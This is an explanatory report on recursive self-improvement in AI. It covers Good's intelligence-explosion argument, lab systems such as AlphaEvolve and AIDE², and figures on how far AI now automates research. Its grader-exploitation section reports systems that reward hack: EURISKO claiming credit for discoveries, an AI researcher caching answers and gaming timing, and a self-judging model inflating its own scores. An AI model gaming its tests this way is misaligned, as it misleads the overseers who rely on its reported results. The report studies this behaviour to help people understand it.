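# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what could trigger a rapid capability explosion, and whether a rival lab could copy the key insight

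## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as an intelligence explosion?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which in turn help more. It can take place within a single program that rewrites its own code, or across a company. At an AI lab, for example, the current model writes software and runs experiments for researchers, the lab uses the results to train a stronger model, and the stronger model does more of the work in the next round. An intelligence explosion is very rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability caused by RSI, though RSI can also go on for years without causing one.

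In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives several reasons to worry about recursive self-improvement. It could advance AI capabilities faster than safety research or public understanding can keep up, and a single badly behaved system could corrupt all of its successors. It could also widen the gap between the leading developer and a rival only a few months behind.

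### Good's argument and the missing step

The idea dates from the first years of AI research. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) imagined a thinking machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could work on designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought no mechanical brain would be of much use until it neared a "critical size", but that many excellent ones would follow soon after, so he expected the change to be quick.

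Later writers usually quote the version Good published six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good also thought the gap between human ability and ultraintelligence was small. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, he thought they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

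Good did not argue for the last step, from better machines to an explosion. A machine that can design a better machine gives us only one improvement, while an explosion requires many, with gains that don't shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor manages a further 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, just as Good supposed, yet the series levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. Even steady gains would not produce an explosion if each round took much longer than the last.

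J. Storrs Hall argued in *Self-Improving AI* (2007) that if humans can build an artificial intellect equal to their own, that intellect can presumably build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Good's explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process has to wait for a scarce input. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier writing did much to spread Good's idea, treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as a set of open questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

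In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines that build other machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his belief that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler ones. Above that level, he thought, they could build machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He had no exact definition of this complexity.

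Zhang and colleagues add that most current programs for autonomous self-improvement level off quickly. In one well-known method, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. This is decent evidence about programs that must judge their own work, but much weaker evidence about a lab that trains a new model each time and checks its ideas by experiment.

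### From "seed AI" to recursive self-improvement

Good's machine designs other machines, whereas Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded an AI research institute, pictured a machine that works on itself. In *Re: AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" for a system that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Such a system would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to develop nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent in an "ultrarapid takeoff".

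Yudkowsky's more technical writing was more guarded. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In human culture, an example of the weak form, knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but people's brains have stayed much the same. In the strong form, the improvements also make the system producing them more intelligent. Yudkowsky warned that a seed AI would at first be poor at engineering, that human programmers would do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, and that one improvement might not lead to another, so nobody could count on exponential growth.

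Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) and think he plausibly coined it. Its meaning has never been settled. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveys types of self-modifying software and says that the strong form of RSI requires a system to improve its own ability to improve. Other writers reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own development. Ord uses it for everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work, whether or not the gains last. This broad sense fits current AI better than the idea of a program editing itself, because a lab usually gets its next system by training a new model.

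### What goes into a better AI system

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. During training, the network makes predictions or attempts tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve its performance. Progress in AI depends on computing power, data, algorithms and the researchers who improve the algorithms.

A lab uses a great deal of computing power, or compute, to train major models and to run finished ones for customers and its own staff. Experiment compute is the part used to test research ideas, often by training many smaller models and comparing them. Data means the text, images, code and practice tasks from which a model learns. Researchers supply ideas, labour and "research taste", which is skill in choosing the questions and experiments worth pursuing.

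Algorithms are the methods by which a lab turns compute and data into a capable model. Researchers measure progress in them by algorithmic efficiency (*A*), the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a model of some fixed ability takes 100 units of compute to train, and a researcher finds a technique that brings the cost down to 50. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled. If the lab still spends 100 units, it gets a model that would have taken 200 units under the old method. That figure of 200 is the lab's effective compute:

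effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If the lab now also buys enough chips to double its training compute, its effective compute rises to 400. This fourfold gain consists of two doublings, one from hardware and one from an idea.

Real gains in efficiency have been large. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. They acknowledge that this is a simple figure. Predicting text is only a rough guide to useful ability, and a technique may save more compute on large models than on small ones.

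These inputs form a loop in which better algorithms, together with training compute, produce a more capable model, which then helps find better algorithms. The generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes. How much each trip yields depends partly on the returns to research (*r*), the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Doubling the effort would make algorithms four times as efficient if *r* were 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* were one half.

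### Assistance, automation, acceleration and explosion

Public discussion of RSI often treats four separate claims as one. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical lab whose human researchers, working without AI, double algorithmic efficiency every twelve months.

**AI already helps with AI research.** Ord's examples include a 2016 AI that found better procedures for training neural networks and a 2022 AI that found a faster way to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. With such help, the imaginary lab might double its efficiency every nine months. If the doubling time then stays at nine months, progress is faster than before but does not keep accelerating.

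**AI fully automates AI research.** At this point, AI can do every task of a lab's human researchers at least as well and as cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues call this "automatability", because a lab might still employ people if adoption were slow or regulators required it. Automation could greatly speed up progress, perhaps to a doubling every three months. But if the easy discoveries had already been made, the next doubling might take four months and the one after that six.

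**Progress accelerates without added inputs.** In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps getting faster while outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power stay fixed. The imaginary lab's doublings would take twelve months, then ten, then eight, with the same staff and the same chips. Inputs must stay fixed because if the lab had also tripled its stock of chips, the chips alone might account for the change. Whether acceleration occurs depends on whether the gains from each round outweigh the growing difficulty of the next. It can occur without full automation, since human researchers can remain part of the loop in the model of Cunningham and colleagues. It may also end if a scarce input later limits progress.

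**Capability explodes.** Acceleration can be too gentle to call an explosion, as when each doubling takes a day less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. If each doubling took half as long as the last, the imaginary lab would need twelve months, then six, then three, and the endless series would take two years in total. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit would stop the process first, but growth might follow the curve across an enormous range of capability before then. Most writers therefore use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for very rapid and accelerating growth. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

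It also matters what is growing. Ord observes that many recent models describe an explosion of efficiency, in which better algorithms let the same chips do the work of more and more AI researchers, without any of them having to be more intelligent than the first. He regards this as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI might improve very quickly at the narrow task of optimising AI systems while its ability in medicine, engineering or management rose much more slowly. People outside the lab might then notice little of what would look like an explosion to those inside it.

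### An insight, a set of weights and a rival

An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that significantly improves AI systems. The faster matrix multiplication in Ord's list is a modest example. Some insights would fit in a paragraph or a page of code. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model.

A competitor with a model's weights can run the model straight away, given enough chips, without knowing how its makers trained it. A competitor with only the insight must first train a new model, which requires compute, data and competent engineers. But the insight can improve every model it trains from then on, and the gain is proportional to the compute it already has. For example, a technique that doubles efficiency gives a lab with 100 units of training compute the equivalent of 200, and a rival with 30 units the equivalent of 60. A competitor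 can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights or the methods behind it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Suppose one lab finds a decisive insight and keeps it secret. Its systems improve rapidly and do more and more of the research on their successors. A rival some months behind sees the results and tries to get the insight by working it out independently, hiring people who know it, or stealing it.

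Before an intelligence explosion, a rival six months behind the leader has a modest disadvantage. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the leader's algorithms are about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. If the leader's algorithms begin to improve ten times as fast, the leader makes what used to be five years of progress in six months, and the same lag becomes a gap of roughly a hundredfold. This is why Ord thinks RSI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

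The scenario assumes that a single discovery can start such a run, whereas many researchers expect a gradual build-up from many small ones. It also assumes that a rival could recognise and copy the insight. Even then, the leader's AI systems might have found several more insights by the time the rival had the first one working.

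## By what steps can AI speed up the research that produces its successor?

AI labs improve their models through many small research projects. One project might look for a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training. A researcher decides the project is worth pursuing and designs an experiment, such as training two small models that differ only in their optimiser. Someone writes the code, and a cluster of chips runs it. The researcher then judges whether any improvement is real. If it is, the lab tries the new optimiser on larger models before using it to train its next major model.

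AI can help at every step, often as an agent, a model that uses tools and works through a long task without a person directing each move. Language models easily produce ideas for experiments, but it is hard to tell in advance which are good. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models' ideas looked more novel than those of human experts, though the advantage narrowed once someone carried the ideas out. Deciding which ideas deserve a large share of a lab's chips takes research taste, and people still make most of those decisions.

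Agents are more dependable at writing and running experiments. They can write the training script, start the run, read the error messages and try again after a crash. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. According to Srikanth and colleagues, recurring faults in such systems include code that drifts away from the original idea and agents that declare success too early.

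How well AI can judge a result depends largely on whether a single number can measure it. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent changes a training script, trains a tiny language model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's score improves. The agent tried roughly 700 changes overnight and kept 20. Those 20 cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent, and the gains held on a model twice as deep.

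The last step of the cycle, checking that a technique works at full size, is the hardest to automate. A technique that saves compute on a small model may save nothing on a large one, and doubling the depth of a tiny model is a poor test because the model is still tiny. No lab can afford hundreds of full-size training runs to find out. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs, some as long as eight days, in which 18 leading models tried to improve an optimiser on their own. The company doubts that methods found this way would necessarily scale up or be used in real model training.

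Speeding up one step of research can save no more than the time that step takes. Suppose a project takes ten days, with four spent coding, four waiting for experiments and two deciding what to do. If an agent did the coding instantly, the project would still take six days. To shorten it much further, AI would have to choose better experiments, so that fewer were needed, or make each one faster.

### The loops inside a lab

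A lab's next system differs from its current one in several ways, and AI can work on each separately. The times below are rough estimates.

| What AI changes | What happens in one cycle | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Software around a model | Edit the agent's instructions, memory or search code, then run it on test tasks | Minutes to hours |
| Low-level chip code | Rewrite a calculation, check the answer and time it | Seconds to minutes |
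| Training methods | Train small models with and without a change, then try it on larger ones | Minutes for a small test, weeks for a large one |
| Training data and practice environments | Create new tasks, filter them and train on them | Hours to weeks |
| A whole new model | Combine the improvements in a major training run and test the result | Months |
| Chip design | Design, manufacture and install new chips | Years |

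One of the quicker self-improvement loops changes the harness, the code around a model that controls its tools, memory and search for solutions. The new version can start work immediately because the model doesn't need retraining. But the model itself stays the same, and better instructions can improve its results only so much.

A slower way to change the model itself is through its training data. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such methods. In one called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, the system discards unsuitable attempts, and the model trains on the rest. In another, a model alternates between planting bugs in real software and repairing them. It learns from both, and the bugs get harder as its repairs get better. People still design the training procedure, but they don't have to write each exercise.

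Even if an AI finished a chip design in an afternoon, it would still have to wait for a factory to make the chip. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that work requiring physical manipulation cannot speed up without limit and will dampen self-improvement.

The loops reinforce one another. Faster chip code makes training experiments cheaper, and a better model writes better chip code. A gain in a fast loop may therefore improve the slower ones, but often by much less, as happened with Google's AlphaEvolve.

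### AlphaEvolve: rewriting code that a program can grade

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models improve an algorithm by editing its code. A person supplies a working program, instructions and an evaluator, a separate program that scores each new version.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop AlphaEvolve uses to improve programs. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes a modification. An evaluator runs and scores the new code, and only the highest-ranking correct programs go into the database for later rounds. AlphaEvolve also preserves variety, for example by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexity, so that the database doesn't fill up with near-copies of one early success.

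Matrix multiplication suits this method well. To multiply large matrices, a chip must divide the work into smaller blocks, and some divisions use its memory much better than others. The evaluator can check that the answer is right and time the calculation, so nobody needs to understand why a particular division is fast. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one matrix multiplication kernel, a low-level program for a chip, 23 percent faster. This shortened the training of Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 1 percent.

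The gap between those two numbers implies that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A 1 percent saving equals roughly four days of progress at the 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues report.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Google Cloud credits it with more efficient arithmetic circuits for Google's next AI chips. The labour saved may matter more. Google DeepMind says that kernel work that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments.

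Gemini models write the programs that AlphaEvolve tests, so when AlphaEvolve finds a faster kernel for Gemini, the improvement feeds back into AlphaEvolve. But AlphaEvolve doesn't change the procedure its designers built for choosing and testing programs.

### LLM-Squared: inventing a training method

LLM-Squared, a 2024 project by Sakana AI with Oxford and Cambridge, used a language model to look for better ways of training language models. It worked on preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the one people preferred. A formula called a loss function penalises the model's mistakes, and its shape determines how much the model changes after a bad mistake, a slight one or a pair it already gets right.

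To search for a better loss function, the language model wrote a new one in code. The system trained another model with it, tested that model and returned the score to the language model, which used the record of earlier attempts to write the next function. The best one, DiscoPOP, blends two known loss functions, logistic and exponential, in proportions that vary from case to case. Sakana describes it as state of the art and written entirely by a language model.

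A new loss function such as DiscoPOP changes what a model learns, whereas a faster kernel only performs the same calculation in less time. DiscoPOP fits in a few lines of code, and any lab that knows the formula can use it. But it did not improve the model that invented it, because it was used to train a different model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Sakana developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a program that rewrites its own code. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

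The system starts with one coding agent, which edits its own code to produce a modified version. The new version attempts a small set of programming tasks and, if it does well enough, a larger set. The system keeps it in an archive and chooses another agent to modify, favouring agents that score well and have produced few successors. A mediocre agent can stay in the archive for a long time and still become the ancestor of a very good one.

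Sakana reports that this process raised the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's score on Polyglot, another coding test, rose from 14 to 31 percent. The underlying language model did not change in these experiments, so all the gains came from the harness.

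This kind of agent is likely to get better at improving itself because editing its own code is a programming task, and the system selects for skill at programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that this reasoning does not apply to agents selected for other skills. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at rewriting its software as a result. They also note that the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a fixed procedure, written by people, to analyze past results and select what the agent should improve.

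### AIDE² and Recursive: automating the researcher

AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026, is aimed directly at AI research. In its inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a goal and a fixed budget in dollars, and improves the code as much as it can. The tasks include training models, solving combinatorial puzzles and improving other agents. In its outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code, and AIDE² keeps the rewrite if the research agent then does better overall.

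The budget covers both the agent's use of a language model and the cost of running its solutions, so a new version can't win simply by spending more. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but AIDE² chooses between versions by a private score on data the agent has not seen.

In one eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites, so the best-known result comes from the luckiest of the three runs. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks that weren't used in the selection.

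The winning changes are fairly ordinary engineering. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and tended to get stuck. The final one divides its attempts among five strategies, from cautious to aggressive, and every five steps it tries improving the current best solution under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of its recent work instead of rereading the whole history as the original did, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments. One added rule, meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed a choice when the team checked it on the outside benchmarks.

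The company Recursive has tested its automated researcher on contests with existing records. Its paper *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the system trained a small language model to a given accuracy 1.3 times as fast as the previous best method. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small model as quickly as possible, it cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. It also worked on 235 kernels, which are pieces of chip code, and closed 18 percent of the remaining gap between existing code and the estimated optimum. These are real advances, but the speedrun gain is under 3 percent, which suggests that little room for improvement may remain once many people have worked on a narrow problem.

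### Is the improved system better at making the next improvement?

A research agent can get better at training models without getting better at redesigning research agents. In that case, each round of self-improvement is at least as hard as it would have been without the earlier rounds, and may be harder because the easy changes have already been made. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if, along a whole sequence of systems, each successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources.

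A fair test gives the old improver and the new one the same starting system and the same budget. Weco ran this experiment and called it an ignition test. The team put the best agent from the first 50 steps of the AIDE² run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent that had driven the original run. Each agent had three attempts of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 for the AI-designed agent and 0.782 for the human-built one.

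Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The AI-designed agent got near its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, but three attempts are too few to show that this was more than chance. A tie with an agent that took two years to build is still respectable, but it isn't evidence that the loop is speeding itself up.

Other systems have done better on the test. Liu and colleagues report results for MetaRSI-v1, which updates its data, harness and model, along with the policies that govern those updates. From the same starting point, the version with an updated improver gained 7.2 points in the next round, while the version without one gained 4.9. Over five rounds, they gained 26.2 and 20.7 points respectively. This is probably the most informative result so far, because it also shows that the gains shrank from round to round in both versions.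 The comparison doesn't account for the resources used to update the improver.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar test of a system called SpecRSI, in which the updated improver gained 6.9 percentage points and the original 5.7.

The largest difference comes from *Hyperagents*, in which Zhang and colleagues extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent could also edit its improver, the part of itself that proposes changes. They developed agents on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then gave these agents an unfamiliar task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped the improver from changing further. Within 50 attempts, it produced agents that scored 0.63, compared with 0 for agents produced by the original improver. When the team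 transferred only the improver, without the agent that did the tasks, the score was 0.62.

The improver had clearly learned something general. It had begun to keep records of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong, which help with almost any project. But the comparison overstates its advantage. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing that simple fault. Most of the head start also disappeared when the team let both versions continue to modify themselves for 200 rounds. The transferred agents reached 0.64 and the ones that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

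*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., September 2026), a broad survey, reaches much the same view. It concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Most of these experiments change a harness while the model stays fixed, so they provide less evidence about a lab that also trains new models. They do show that a system's ability to edit itself doesn't automatically make its improvement accelerate.

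### How a system can exploit its grader

A self-improving system keeps any change that raises its score, even if the change does nothing else. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb and rated each rule by its usefulness. One rule discovered nothing important but rose almost to the top of the ratings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a discovery. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, treats this as an early case of reward hacking, or raising a score without doing the job the score is meant to measure.

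Modern systems also try to game their tests. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* says that Recursive's AI researcher tried to do so on all three of its benchmarks. Some of its chip programs stored earlier answers instead of calculating new ones, or exploited how the test measured time. The company had to keep tightening its checks.

The danger is greater when a model grades its own work. Suppose a model slightly overrates long answers. If it trains on the answers it rates most highly, the next version will write longer ones and may overrate length even more. Scores go up every round while accuracy stays the same, and nothing inside the loop reveals the mistake. Huxiu describes a real example, Meta-Rewarding, in which a model judged answers and then judged its own judgements. Over time the judge drifted towards giving high scores.

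Honest errors can cause similar trouble. When a system tries 99 rewrites and selects by score, it is likely to pick some that were just lucky. In AIDE², a lucky rewrite becomes the starting point for all later work, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that one mistaken comparison could derail the search.

Keeping the grader out of the system's reach helps. Weco tested its agents on chip code, a kind of task that AIDE² had not used for selection, and checked whether the apparent speedups survived when the code ran inside real training programs. The share of misleading results from reward hacking fell from 55 percent with the original agent to 32 percent with the final one, or from about 21 to 12 of only 38 cases. In tests of an automated researcher, Anthropic drew some of the final test questions from different datasets than the training examples and removed patterns that the system might exploit.

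A fixed test causes a different problem. Once an agent has learned everything the test can measure, further improvements no longer show up in its score. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a method meant to get past this ceiling. The team's companion article, *who evaluates the evaluator*, explains that the method improves the evaluators along with the agents. The evaluators can therefore introduce errors too. Liu and colleagues conclude that such systems still need to be checked against an independent standard. The most convincing check for a lab, but also the slowest and most expensive, is to train a full-size model and see how it performs on real work.

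## How much of AI research does AI do, and how much faster does it go?

AI now writes most of the code at some leading labs and helps run many of their experiments, while people still choose the projects and judge the results. The resulting speedup is less certain. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimate their own gain at about fourfold, but in a controlled trial in early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. AI agents asked to answer a whole research question by themselves have mostly done badly.

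### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has some of the most detailed figures from inside a lab. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

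In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, compared with what they would produce without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought hard about the question.

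Claude has also become better at working without correction. On the most open-ended programming tasks, its success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because another Claude model judges which sessions succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally take two or three days.

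Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program for training a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original program is, so we shouldn't expect a real training run to speed up 52-fold. But every model starts from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 times is a very large improvement between models.

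The company's test of research judgement is harder to interpret. Anthropic searched real working sessions for 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human's or the AI's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

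Anthropic picked those moments because the human choice was poor. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If we take 64 and 20 percent at face value, Claude would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were poor, which seems unlikely at a leading lab. The test does show that the models are improving and that asking one can help a researcher who is stuck.

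OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its staff use AI. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. Staff use of agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), grew about 22-fold. OpenAI acknowledges that neither number measures research progress.

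The same announcement includes an "RSI Index", which combines several tests based on AI research work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 57.9 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper model) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 50.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Writing kernels for chips | 29.3% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
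| NanoGPT (a small language model) | 2.65% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| Improving another model after its initial training | 38.8% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

Sol's largest gain was on kernels, where a program can easily check and time the answer. Sol did slightly worse than the cheaper Terra on two of the tests, so the index probably depends on more than a model's general strength. The index is also hard to track over time, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the next generation, gives scores on dozens of tests but no RSI Index.

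### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It declared the goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal. OpenAI next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

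At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. However, an hour of an agent's time is not necessarily equivalent to an hour of a person's. Researchers often run four or more agents at once, and time spent on dead ends counts towards the total as much as time spent solving the problem.

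OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using a classification by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch divides a frontier lab's work into more than sixty tasks across six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. This share may understate the agents' influence on planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

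Technical help from AI seems to save people work. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them.

Agents still need a good deal of supervision. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but it means the company does not yet have an agent that can work unsupervised for days.

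The labs' formal safety assessments also don't describe their models as automated researchers. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the three models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although it treated all three as High in biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the autumn 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

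### Why more code is not the same as faster research

Faster coding shortens only the coding part of a project, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share goes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. For the job to go four times as fast, coding would have to have taken about 86 percent of the time originally. So if Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold gain, AI must be speeding up much of their work besides coding.

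Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so people presumably still have to look for the other two thirds.

The supply of chips also limits how many experiments researchers can run. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI points out that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, so the agents don't account for the whole increase.

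AI also changes which tasks people do, which makes the speedup harder to measure. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that would not have been done otherwise, so the four years can't be counted as labour saved.

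The same thing happens on a smaller scale every day. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish an important experiment and an interactive chart of the results in one week. Each would have taken a week and a half without AI, so the researcher has worked 3 times as fast. But if the chart is worth almost nothing, the researcher would not have made it by hand, and the week's work is worth only about 1.5 times what the researcher would have produced in a week without AI.

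### Speed-ups in trials and surveys

The best way to measure a speed-up is to choose at random which tasks people can use AI for. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. As Fortune reported, the developers expected AI to make them faster, but they took about 20 percent longer when they could use it.

METR also found that the developers believed AI had saved them roughly 20 percent of their working time, overestimating the savings by about 40 percentage points on average. This error matters for almost every figure from inside the labs, since most productivity estimates rely on staff's own reports. The slowdown is much less informative about current research, because the trial was small, the participants already knew their projects very well, and the tools of early 2025 could do far less than the agents of 2026.

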